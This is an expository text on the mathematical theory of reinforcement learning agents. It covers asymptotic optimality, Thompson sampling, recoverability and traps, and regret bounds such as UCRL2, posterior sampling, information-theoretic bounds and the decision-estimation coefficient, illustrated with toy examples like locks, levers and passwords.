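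Even when a mistake can be undone, undoing it can take a long time. Suppose a lock has two buttons and a secret code of ten presses. A correct press advances the lock one place, a wrong one sends it back to the start, and the agent sees nothing until the lock opens. The agent then earns 1 per step until it presses the wrong button, which closes the lock again. An agent that presses at random needs 2,046 presses on average to open the lock, after which it knows the code. If its effective horizon is a million steps, it loses about 0.2% of its reward this way. With a code of 40 presses, the average is about 2 trillion, so the same agent has almost no chance of opening the lock in time. Both locks belong to a learnable class, but for any fixed discount factor below one, the class contains locks whose codes are too long for the agent to find in time.

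### Patience and the Bayes-optimal agent

The last section showed that if a countable class is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policies learn it, provided the prior gives every environment positive weight. However, *Performance guarantees* notes that computing these policies is usually intractable, so a practical algorithm is more likely to satisfy some regret bound than to be Bayes-optimal.

The theorem also relies on the agent becoming more patient. Take the repeated safe-or-risky choice from the last section, and give the good environment a prior weight of only 0.001. Trying the risky action once gains 0.4 in the good case and costs $0.4(1-\gamma)$ in the bad one. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if

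$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}>1-\gamma,$$

that is, if the effective horizon is longer than 999 steps. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.99 never takes the risk. If the environment is good, the agent has a regret of 0.4 and no amount of time will correct it. With γ = 0.9999, the agent takes the risk on the first step and has no regret in the good case. The prior excludes nothing, but the less patient agent behaves as if it did.

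### Optimality in the long run

Another tradition keeps the agent's discounting fixed and asks how well the agent plays after a long time. Write $h_t$ for the history up to time $t$ and $V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ for the expected reward of following π in μ from that point on, rescaled so that it again lies between 0 and 1. Let $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ be the most that any policy could expect from there. The agent's shortfall at time $t$ is

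$$V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t),$$

measured on the histories that the agent's own policy produces. A policy is asymptotically optimal for a class if the shortfall goes to zero over time in every environment of the class.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes two forms of asymptotic optimality. The strong form requires the shortfall to go to zero. The weak form requires only that the average shortfall over all steps so far goes to zero, so the agent may keep making bad mistakes forever if the fraction of steps they take up goes to zero. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a third form, optimality in mean, which requires the expected shortfall to go to zero. It also permits endless mistakes, as long as their probability goes to zero. Neither optimality in mean nor the weak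 form implies the other.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable deterministic environments. Suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives none. A strongly optimal policy must eventually earn nearly 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the next 29 steps carry a quarter of the weight, so after some time $T$ the policy never plays down 29 times in a row. A second environment is identical except that, from time $T$ on, a run of 29 downs unlocks a reward of 1 for every later down. The policy never makes such a run, so it still earns at most 0.5, although it could have earned about 0.75 by playing down from time $T$ on.

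This argument can fail for an agent that randomises. Suppose the agent plays down at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/29}$ until it finds the reward. This probability goes to zero, so if there is no reward to find, the agent's shortfall also goes to zero. But the chance of 29 downs in a row starting at step $t$ is about $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ over all steps is infinite, so with probability 1 such runs keep occurring. However, exploration declines very slowly. The agent still plays down 62% of the time after a million steps, and the figure falls to 1% only after $10^{58}$ steps.

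Leike and colleagues left open whether any randomising policy could be strongly optimal in general. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, answered this with an agent that is strongly optimal with probability 1 in all computable environments, including random ones. The agent needs a bounded horizon, and it explores more often when it expects to learn more from exploring. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves a slightly weaker guarantee for an agent that does not build a model of its environment. This agent's shortfall eventually stays below a chosen ε. If several such agents interact and the theorem's assumptions hold for each, every agent's policy is eventually within ε of its best response to the others.

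Simpler agents can achieve weak optimality. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of all computable deterministic environments and acts on the first one that fits its history. At step $k$, with probability $1/k$, it also starts a burst of $\log k$ random actions. The bursts eventually outlast any fixed horizon, and there are infinitely many of them, so the random actions will at some point match the best policy for long enough to expose a wrong model. With natural logarithms, exploration takes up only about 95 of the first million steps.

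No computer can run this agent, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that every computable deterministic policy fails even the weak test. For any such policy, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 exactly when the agent's action differs from the one the policy prescribes. This environment is computable because the policy is.

The discount function also matters. If step $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, half of the remaining weight at step $t$ lies in the next $t$ steps, so the agent grows more patient with age. To explore for a full horizon at step 1,000, it must explore for about 1,000 steps, which is half of all the steps it has taken by the time it finishes. It has to do this infinitely often, so its average shortfall does not converge to zero, and no deterministic policy is weakly optimal.

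### Thompson sampling

Leike and colleagues' main example is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for what are now called bandit problems. The agent starts with a prior over a countable class of environments and updates it by Bayes' rule. It draws an environment at random from its current posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment.

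The intuition is clearest in deterministic environments. If the agent draws an environment with higher rewards than the real one, it follows the best policy for that environment, earns less than predicted, and shifts weight away from it. An environment with rewards that are too low can keep its weight longer, since its best policy may earn exactly the predicted amount. But the agent occasionally draws an environment close to the truth, earns more than the pessimistic environment allows, and reduces that environment's weight. When rewards are random, a low reward may just be bad luck, so the general proof uses different tools. It shows that the weights converge and that the environments still carrying weight make nearly the same predictions as the true one.

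Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because it commits to each drawn policy for a whole horizon. In a counterexample from the same paper, the agent keeps returning to a path that might have opened since it last checked. After the first wasted step along the path, the agent always takes a second, although turning back would be better in the true environment. Its shortfall after that first step is at least $\gamma(1-\gamma)/2$, and this happens infinitely often.

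In the safe-or-risky choice, Thompson sampling eventually draws the good environment, tries the risky action and learns which environment it is in, whereas the impatient Bayes-optimal agent never does. At γ = 0.99, each draw has probability 0.001 of being the good environment, and the agent's observations don't change this probability until it tries the risky action. If each draw lasts 459 steps, this takes nearly half a million steps on average. The agent is asymptotically optimal, but in the good environment its regret from the first step is almost 0.4, practically the same as if it never took the risk.

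Thompson sampling can also lose more reward by exploring than it gains from what it finds. Leike and colleagues describe a set of $n$ bandits in which the first lever always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one of the other $n$ levers gives 1, and the rest give 0. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the Bayes-optimal agent settles for the first lever and misses $\varepsilon n$ of reward over $n$ steps. Thompson sampling tries about half the levers before it finds the best one, so it misses about $n/2$. With $n=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, Thompson sampling misses about 50, compared with 0.1 for the Bayes-optimal agent.

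A Bayes-optimal agent can do better in the long run if its horizon grows as it ages. Leike explains a result of Hutter's on finite-state MDPs that are ergodic, meaning that the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does. A badly chosen prior can keep an agent with a bounded horizon from ever learning such an MDP. But if the horizon grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly optimal, because exploring the MDP to any given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps, and their share of the horizon shrinks toward zero. Learnability relies on the same mechanism, but in Hutter's result a single agent becomes more patient over its lifetime.

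### From long-run play to regret

Asymptotic optimality doesn't by itself limit regret, because it ignores any finite stretch of time. An agent could do lasting damage early on and then act optimally. Leike and colleagues rule this out with a condition called recoverability, which compares two agents. One has followed the best policy from the start, and the other has followed any other policy up to time $t$ and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from time $t$ on goes to zero as $t$ grows, even for the most damaging policy.

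Let $R_m(\pi,\mu)$ be the total undiscounted reward that π misses in the first $m$ steps, compared with the best policy for those steps. If μ is recoverable, π is asymptotically optimal in mean there, and the discount function is suitable, Leike and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{R_m(\pi,\mu)}{m}\to0\quad\text{as }m\to\infty.$$

The discount function must meet three conditions. Every step must have positive weight, or the agent could waste the steps that have none. The weights must decrease over time, because if they oscillated, the agent could save its low-reward actions for the steps with the least weight. And the effective horizon must grow more slowly than time, so that exploring for one horizon takes up a shrinking share of the agent's lifetime.

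Ordinary geometric discounting, with weights $\gamma^t$, meets all three conditions, but the theorem rarely applies to it beyond bandits because a constant horizon makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives none, with a ten-step walk between them. At γ = 0.99, an agent in the wrong room loses $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 10% of its future value, whether it is there at step 100 or step 100 million. The loss never goes to zero, so the environment isn't recoverable. With weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the horizon grows roughly like $\sqrt t$, and the same walk loses the agent about 5% of its future value at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step a million. Leike and colleagues note that with a growing horizon, every communicating POMDP with finitely many states is recoverable.

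Without recoverability, even the best discounted policy can miss a constant share of reward. For example, an agent with γ = 0.5 prefers a single reward of 1 to a reward of 0.4 at every step.

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1, another always gives 0, and a bird pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It loses a reward of 20 in the first million steps. But each time it is about to pull the bad lever, its shortfall is at least 1−γ, so the shortfall does not converge to zero. It seems odd to fault the bird for this, and regret looks like the better measure here.

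A short calculation links the theorem to learnability. Discounted regret is never more than a weighted average of the undiscounted regret per step over different periods:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,\gamma)\le\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)^2\,m\,\gamma^{m-1}\;\frac{R_m(\pi,\mu)}{m}.$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)^2m\gamma^{m-1}$ add up to 1 and shift towards longer periods as γ approaches 1, so if $R_m/m$ goes to zero, the discounted regret does too. Thompson sampling with a suitable growing horizon therefore learns every countable class of recoverable environments, using a single policy that does not depend on γ. For countable classes, this gives a proof of the earlier theorem on communicating POMDPs. The proof gives no convergence rate, which Leike and colleagues think is probably unavoidable for classes this general.

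### Scoring the agent from where it stands

Many papers on discounted MDPs use yet another kind of regret. As the agent moves through states $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, they add up its shortfalls along the way:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(V^*(s_t)-V^{\pi_t}(s_t)\bigr).$$

*Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) takes $\pi_t$ to be the policy the agent is using at step $t$, valued as if the agent would keep it forever. Earlier papers instead value what the agent will actually do, including what it will learn later. For example, suppose the bird from the first section pulls the third lever once more and then switches to the first for good. Its shortfall is 0.6 if we treat its current policy as permanent, but only 0.006 if we value its actual future at γ = 0.99.

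Weak asymptotic optimality requires the average shortfall to vanish, so the sum must grow more slowly than $T$. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) gives the first algorithm that achieves the best possible worst-case rate for discounted regret and also has a bound that adapts to how random the environment is.

A related measure counts the steps at which the shortfall is at least ε. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on Bayesian exploration, gives the standard definition. An algorithm is PAC-MDP (PAC means "probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1−δ, the number of these steps is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and the effective horizon. Leike and colleagues describe optimality in mean as a weaker, related guarantee without a rate.

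The best bound for MDPs that Leike could report in 2016 was one that Lattimore and Hutter had derived in 2012. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it allows about

$$\frac{K}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

bad steps, leaving out logarithmic factors, where $K$ is the number of transitions between states that have nonzero probability. For $K=100$, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 4 million steps, or 40,000 effective horizons. All of them could fall at the beginning of the agent's life, and making the agent more patient doesn't help, because the bound grows in proportion to the horizon. So the bound doesn't show that regret from the first step is small.

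*PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) proves a matching lower bound. In its hard MDP, the agent waits in one state for about a full horizon before choosing between actions that are hard to tell apart. If it intends to choose wrongly, every step of the wait can count as bad, so one wrong choice produces about 1/(1−γ) bad steps. The length of the wait depends on γ, so the hard MDP is different for each discount factor, and the bound doesn't prevent regret from going to zero in any fixed communicating MDP.

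*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) bounds the number of bad steps for a finite class of deterministic environments, which need not be MDPs. The agent picks the environment that offers the highest reward among those that fit its history, and follows the best policy for it until an observation contradicts it. If none ever does, the agent receives the reward it expected, which is at least as much as it could get in the true environment. Each contradiction removes an environment from the class. On the same scale as before, the number of bad steps is at most $|H|\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$, where $|H|$ is the number of environments. For six environments, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is about 2,760.

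All of these measures compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position, even if its own mistakes put it there. Suppose a machine pays 0.5 per step until the agent presses a button that breaks it permanently. An agent that presses the button on its first step has a shortfall of 0.5 at that step and zero afterwards, because no policy can then earn anything. Its total shortfall stays at 0.5, it has made only one bad step, and it is strongly asymptotically optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) remarks that an agent in a trap is finally acting optimally. Lattimore and Hutter had noticed the problem in 2011 and thought it unavoidable for learning algorithms, including those with PAC guarantees, in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

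Regret measured from the first step does include the damage. An agent that presses the button immediately has a regret of 0.5 at every discount factor. If the agent waits until step 5,000, its regret is almost zero at γ = 0.99, but it is 0.3 at γ = 0.9999 and approaches 0.5 as γ approaches 1. Learnability therefore rules out agents that break the machine at any fixed time, but it allows damage that comes late enough relative to the horizon. An agent that always waits ten effective horizons before pressing the button has a regret of only about 0.00002.

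Now suppose the button might instead double the machine's reward. An asymptotically optimal agent has to press it at some point, because an agent that never presses it might forgo half its possible reward forever. Leike concludes that such an agent must explore every trap, in case there is treasure inside. This class of two environments has an asymptotically optimal policy but isn't learnable, because pressing the button at the start gives a regret of 0.5 if it breaks the machine, and never pressing it gives a regret of 0.5 if it doubles the reward.

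## Known regret rates when the environment is among the agent's hypotheses

If an agent can recover from its mistakes and its hypothesis class contains the true environment, theorists can often prove bounds on its regret. These bounds usually limit the total undiscounted reward the agent misses in $T$ steps, and they typically grow like √T.

The square root already appears in the lever problem. Suppose a bird has $k$ levers and $T$ pulls, and one lever pays slightly more often than the rest. If the bird divides its pulls evenly, it pulls each lever $T/k$ times, which lets it estimate each payout probability to within about $\sqrt{k/T}$. If the best lever is better by only that much, the bird can't reliably find it, so it loses about $\sqrt{k/T}$ on most pulls, or $\sqrt{kT}$ in total. This difference is roughly the worst case, because a bigger one would be easier to find and a smaller one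 would reduce the loss per pull. The $\sqrt{kT}$ loss is the lower bound for bandits, and it matches the earlier upper bound of $\sqrt{2kT}$ up to a constant.

The hardest bandit is different for each $T$. For a fixed set of levers, regret can grow much more slowly, in proportion to $\log T$ divided by the gap in average reward between the best lever and the next best.

### Optimism

For MDPs, the modern theory starts with UCRL2, an algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed and analysed. The agent knows the number of states $S$ and the number of actions $A$, but not the rewards or transition probabilities. It repeats four steps:

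1. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state and what followed, and uses the observed frequencies as estimates.
2. It builds a confidence set, which contains every MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities lie within certain margins of the estimates. The margins are wide enough that the set contains the true MDP with high probability.
3. It finds the MDP in the set with the highest achievable average reward, along with a nearly optimal policy for it. To do this, it plans as if each transition led to the most valuable state as often as the margins allow.
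4. It follows this policy until it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state. Then it goes back to step 1.

The doubling rule keeps replanning rare. With 10 states and 5 actions, the agent replans at most 864 times in its first million steps.

Like Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent in the last section, UCRL2 has almost no regret when it earns as much reward as its plan predicted, as long as the confidence set contains the true MDP. If it earns less, it must have been using actions whose effects it had estimated wrongly, and each use of an action narrows the margin of error in the estimate of that action's effects.

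How much a misjudged transition costs depends on how hard it is to get back. Jaksch and colleagues measure this by the diameter. For two states $s$ and $s'$, take the policy that gets from $s$ to $s'$ fastest on average and count its expected steps. The diameter $D$ is the largest such number over all pairs of states:

$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\min_\pi\mathbb{E}^\pi[\text{steps from }s\text{ to }s'].$$

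An MDP has a finite diameter exactly when it is communicating. For example, two rooms joined by a ten-step walk have a diameter of about 10. An agent in the wrong room can reach the right one in ten steps, so it misses at most ten steps of reward.

Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, UCRL2's total regret satisfies

$$R_T\le 34\,DS\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)}$$

for every $T$ above 1. The proof adds up the margins. An action tried $N$ times has a margin of order $\sqrt{S/N}$, leaving out logarithms, and an error of that size costs at most about $D$ times as much reward. If the agent spreads its $T$ steps over all $SA$ pairs of states and actions, the terms $1/\sqrt N$ add up to about $\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying the three factors $D$, $\sqrt S$ and $\sqrt{SAT}$ gives $DS\sqrt{AT}$.

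They also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ in some MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$, provided that $S$ and $A$ are at least 10 and that $D$ and $T$ are large enough. The two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### A hundred and seventy billion steps

Even for a small MDP with 10 states, 5 actions and a diameter of 10, the UCRL2 bound on average regret with δ = 0.05 falls below 0.1 only after about 170 billion steps. At a thousand steps per second, that would take more than five years.

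The bound is larger than $T$ for the first 1.4 billion steps, so an agent could earn nothing during that time and still satisfy it, even in an MDP where a reward of 1 was available at every step.

UCRL2 almost certainly learns faster than this. Much of the delay comes from the margins, which have to be wide enough for the proof. After 1,000 tries of every action in every state, the estimated transition probabilities for each action may still be off by a total of 1.5, and two distributions can differ by at most 2. If regret were $\sqrt{DSAT}$, with no constant and no logarithm, average regret per step would fall to 0.1 after 50,000 steps.

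This makes regret bounds awkward as a criterion of rationality. A criterion that only fixes how regret grows with $T$ doesn't distinguish an agent that learns in 50,000 steps from one that needs 170 billion. If the criterion includes the constant, it depends on a number that mostly reflects how the bound was proved. The rate does separate agents that learn from agents that never do, and it shows which features of an environment make learning slow, but we can't use it to judge whether an agent with a lifetime of a million steps acted well.

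### Closing the gap for continuing MDPs

The diameter can exaggerate the difficulty of an MDP. Suppose a building has a cupboard that takes 1,000 steps to reach and contains nothing useful. The diameter is at least 1,000, but an agent that never learns the way to the cupboard loses nothing. Later work replaces the diameter with the bias span, written sp, the largest difference in long-run total reward between any two starting states for an agent that acts optimally. The bias span is never larger than the diameter and can be far smaller.

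The corresponding lower bound is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}\,SAT}$. Zhang and Ji matched it in 2019, up to logarithms, but their algorithm required a bound on the span in advance and involved optimisation problems for which they had no efficient method. Boone and Zhang's *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) removed both limitations with a polynomial-time algorithm. This algorithm is also optimistic, but it uses the agent's data to estimate how much more one state is worth than another and discards optimistic plans that conflict with these estimates.

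Boone and Zhang's bound is optimal in the limit of large $T$. It has a second term, of order $\mathrm{sp}\,S^{5/2}A^{3/2}T^{9/20}$, which grows slightly more slowly than the leading $\sqrt{T}$ term but starts out much larger. With a span of 10, 10 states and 5 actions, the second term is larger than the first until about $10^{64}$ steps, if we ignore logarithms and assume equal constants.

### Posterior sampling

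Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) is Thompson sampling applied to MDPs. Strens proposed it in 2000, and Osband, Van Roy and Russo proved the first regret bound for it in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013). In their setting, the environment restarts every τ steps, and the agent draws a new MDP from its posterior at the start of each episode.

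The proof has to deal with the fact that regret depends on the best policy for the true MDP, which the agent never observes. But if the prior describes how the true MDP μ was chosen, then, given the agent's data, μ has the same distribution as the sampled MDP $\mu_k$. The best achievable values in the two are therefore equal on average. Writing $V^\pi_\mu$ for the expected reward of π over one episode in μ, and $\pi_k$ for the agent's policy, this gives

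$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^*_\mu-V^{\pi_k}_\mu\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^{\pi_k}_{\mu_k}-V^{\pi_k}_\mu\bigr].$$

The right-hand side no longer includes the best policy for μ. It is the error in the agent's forecast of its own reward, which shrinks as the agent collects data on the states it visits.

Osband and colleagues prove that PSRL has Bayesian regret of order $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, under any prior. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) lowers this to $\tau\sqrt{SAT}$. In simulations, PSRL clearly outperforms UCRL2. One likely reason is that UCRL2 allows for the worst error in every state and action at once, which is very unlikely, while PSRL uses a single draw from the agent's beliefs, which contains a more typical mixture of errors.

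These bounds apply to regret averaged over a prior. The inequality from the section on Bayesian regret turns them into guarantees for each MDP with positive prior weight, but priors over transition probabilities are usually continuous and give each individual MDP zero weight. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that PSRL may therefore learn slowly in some hard MDPs. It also reports that several later algorithms, which add some optimism to posterior sampling, have tight worst-case bounds.

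The table gives the best proved rates, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. For episodic MDPs, $N$ is the number of episodes and τ is the number of steps in each. Rewards are scaled so that each episode's total lies between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities can vary from step to step within an episode.

| Environment | Worst-case regret achieved | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with $k$ actions | $\sqrt{kT}$ | $\sqrt{kT}$ |
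| Episodic MDP | $\sqrt{\tau SAN}$ | $\sqrt{\tau SAN}$ |
| Continuing MDP, UCRL2 | $DS\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{DSAT}$ |
| Continuing MDP, using the bias span | $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}\,SAT}$ | $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}\,SAT}$ |

### The same rates with discounting

The last section bounded discounted regret by a weighted average of undiscounted regret per step. If $R_m\le C\sqrt m$ for every $m$, that inequality becomes

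$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,\gamma)\le(1-\gamma)^2\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{m-1}C\sqrt m\approx0.89\,C\sqrt{1-\gamma}$$

for γ close to 1, which confirms the rough correspondence between √T and $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ from the first section.

Two details need care with UCRL2. Its bound compares the agent with the best long-run average reward, which can differ from the best reward over a finite period by about $D$ in total, and this adds about $D(1-\gamma)$. The bound also fails with probability up to δ. A fixed δ would leave a fixed amount of possible regret, but if δ is set to 1−γ, failures add at most 1−γ. The resulting bound is of order

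$$DS\sqrt{A(1-\gamma)\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

In the example with 10 states, it falls below 0.1 at an effective horizon of about 240 billion steps. With $C=\sqrt{DSA}$ and no logarithm, a horizon of about 39,000 steps is enough.

This is a regret bound of the kind Kosoy's proposal requires, with one function $f(\gamma)$ for all MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and a diameter of at most $D$. It is also one of the few fully worked-out examples. But this class is small compared with the range of environments a general agent might meet. The main problem is $S$, since even a hundred on-off switches have $2^{100}$ possible states.

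### Counting information instead of states

An agent that knows a lot in advance should have less regret than one that knows nothing, but UCRL2's bound is the same for both. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) proves a regret bound for bandits that depends on what the agent already believes.

Let $A^*$ be the best action. The agent doesn't know which one it is, but its prior gives each action $a$ a probability $p(a)$ of being the best. The entropy

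$$\mathrm{Ent}(A^*)=-\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

measures this uncertainty. It is zero if the agent is sure, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln k$, if all $k$ actions are equally likely to be best. The information ratio at a given step is

$$\Gamma=\frac{(\text{expected regret at this step})^2}{\text{expected reduction in the entropy of }A^*}.$$

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this ratio as roughly the cost of each bit of information about the best action. If it never exceeds $\bar\Gamma$, the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling over $T$ steps is at most

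$$\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,\mathrm{Ent}(A^*)\,T}.$$

The proof bounds expected regret at step $t$ by $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma I_t}$, where $I_t$ is the information the agent gains about $A^*$ at that step. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these bounds sum to at most $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma T \sum_t I_t}$ over $T$ steps. The total information gained, $\sum_t I_t$, is at most the initial entropy of $A^*$.

With $k$ actions, the ratio is at most $k/2$. A bird that thinks three levers are equally likely to be best has a regret of at most 128 over 10,000 pulls. If it is 98% sure of one lever and splits the remaining 2% between the other two, its regret is at most 41.

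The ratio can be much smaller when trying one action gives information about others. If each action has $d$ known features and its expected reward is a linear function of them, the ratio is at most $d/2$, however many actions there are. For 1,000 actions with five features, this lowers the limit on the ratio from 500 to 2.5. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) extends the method to problems with so many actions that the entropy becomes too large for a useful bound.

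Kosoy wanted similar results for MDPs, because a general agent should have a prior that favours simple environments, and its regret should reflect how much it has left to learn. Kosoy's first such bound, for deterministic MDPs, depends on the entropy of the prior over environments and on what Kosoy calls the prediction dimension. This is the length of the longest possible series of state-action pairs in which each outcome is still uncertain given the earlier ones. It is at most $SA$ and can be far lower.

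One example is a row of 100 cells, each on or off. At every step, the same unknown rule updates each cell based on its own state, the states of its two neighbours and which of two actions the agent chose. The reward is the average over all cells of an unknown function of the cell's neighbourhood. This MDP has $2^{100}$ states, so UCRL2's bound is useless. But the prediction dimension is at most 24, because there are only eight possible neighbourhoods, and for each one the agent has to learn the effects of two actions and one reward value.

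In *Dimensional regret without resets*, Kosoy describes a weakness of this bound. Regret falls like the square root of 1−γ with restarts but only like the cube root without them, and attempts to include random transitions made the rate even worse. Kosoy therefore used a different method to prove a square-root bound for random MDPs without restarts, as long as the agent can never lose long-term value. The new bound depends on the bias span and several measures of the dimension of the hypothesis class, but not on the entropy of the prior, so strong and correct prior beliefs do not improve it. Kosoy considered the better rate more important.

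### The password

One might hope for a bound that depends only on how complex the environment is and how easily the agent can move around in it. It would have the form

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_\gamma,\mu,\gamma)\le c\,K^{a}D^{b}(1-\gamma)^{r},$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment, $D$ is its diameter, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $r$ are positive constants. Russo and Van Roy's result makes this look plausible, since $K$ is roughly the amount of information the agent has to learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows that no such bound is possible.

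The counterexample is a variant of the lock with a secret code from the last section. The agent types a password of $n$ binary digits into a terminal and can see what it has typed. The terminal clears a wrong password only after the last digit, and the right password gives the agent a reward of 1 per step until it logs out.

Describing this environment takes $n$ bits for the password, plus a fixed number for the rules. The diameter is about $2n$, because an agent that knows the password can finish a wrong attempt and then type the right one. But an agent that doesn't know the password needs about $2^{n-1}$ attempts on average, whatever its method, since a failed attempt rules out only one password.

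Suppose the password has 60 digits, the rules take another 100 bits to describe, and the agent's effective horizon is $2^{40}$ steps, or about a trillion. A regret bound of $KD\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ would then be about 0.02. But if all passwords are equally likely, the agent has less than one chance in a million of logging in within ten horizons, so its average regret is almost 1. Changing the exponents or constants doesn't make the bound hold. When the password length $n$ is large enough, $2^n$ exceeds any given power of $n$, so we can choose a horizon that makes the bound tiny while leaving the agent almost no chance of guessing right.

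This is consistent with the earlier theorems. The terminal has a separate state for each string the agent might have typed, so $S$ is around $2^n$ and UCRL2's bound is correspondingly large. If we treat each complete password as one action in Russo and Van Roy's analysis, the entropy is only about $0.69n$, but the information ratio is enormous because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the password.

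*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* attributes the problem to how theorists formulate guarantees, not to the agent. This seems right, since nobody would call a person irrational for failing to guess a 60-digit password. A regret bound can allow for passwords by including a factor exponential in $K$, as the inequality between Bayesian regret and regret in a single environment does when the prior weight is $2^{-K}$. But this makes the bound extremely weak for every environment with a long description, including those that an agent could learn quickly by noticing patterns. A good criterion would have to distinguish long descriptions that the agent can learn piece by piece from those it can only guess as a whole.

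### The decision-estimation coefficient

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, by Dylan Foster and co-authors, defines a quantity that makes this distinction. In each of a series of independent rounds, the agent chooses a policy, follows it for one episode and observes the outcome. The environment then restarts. The true environment belongs to a known hypothesis class $H$.

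Suppose the agent's current best guess is an environment $\bar\mu$. It chooses a probability distribution $p$ over policies, and an opponent then chooses the true environment from $H$. The decision-estimation coefficient is the value of this game:

$$\mathrm{dec}_\lambda(H,\bar\mu)=\inf_p\sup_{\mu\in H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\Bigl[V^*_\mu-V^\pi_\mu-\lambda\,d^2\bigl(\mu(\pi),\bar\mu(\pi)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

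Here $\mu(\pi)$ is the distribution of the agent's observations and rewards when it follows π in μ, and $d^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. The opponent tries to give the agent high regret but incurs a penalty, scaled by λ, if the agent's observations would show that its guess was wrong. (Foster and co-authors write γ for λ, but their γ is not a discount factor.) If the coefficient is low, the agent can always choose so that it either does well or learns something. The coefficient of the whole class, $\mathrm{dec}_\lambda(H)$, is the largest value over all guesses $\bar\mu$ in $H$.

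For a bandit with $k$ actions, it is of order $k/\lambda$. For the password, let each complete password be one action that pays 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, and let the guess be a terminal that no password opens. The agent's best distribution is uniform. It has probability $2^{-n}$ of trying any particular password, so the coefficient is

$$1-\frac{1+2\lambda}{2^n},$$

which stays above 1/2 until λ is about a quarter of $2^n$. The coefficient is therefore large for passwords even though their descriptions are short.

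The main theorems bound the best achievable worst-case regret over $T$ rounds from both sides. Up to constants and logarithms of $T$,

$$\max_\lambda\min\{\mathrm{dec}_\lambda T,\ \lambda\}\;\lesssim\;\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;\min_\lambda\max\{\mathrm{dec}_\lambda T,\ \lambda\ln|H|\}$$

for a finite class, where both sides use a version of the coefficient restricted to environments that don't offer much more reward than the guess. For bandits, setting $kT/\lambda$ equal to λ gives $\lambda=\sqrt{kT}$, which is the familiar rate. The upper bound comes from an algorithm that estimates the environment from past data, solves the game for that estimate and draws its next policy from the solution. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains, the same quantity thus limits what any agent can achieve and determines how much this agent should explore.

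If the class isn't too hard to estimate, regret per round can go to zero exactly when the coefficient falls fast enough as λ grows. This is close to a general answer to which classes an agent can learn, but the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor that depends on $\ln|H|$. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) improves other parts of the bounds without removing this factor. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) explains that the coefficient captures the difficulty of exploring but not necessarily that of estimating. For bandits with $d$ linear features, for instance, the coefficient gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$, while the true rate is $d\sqrt T$.

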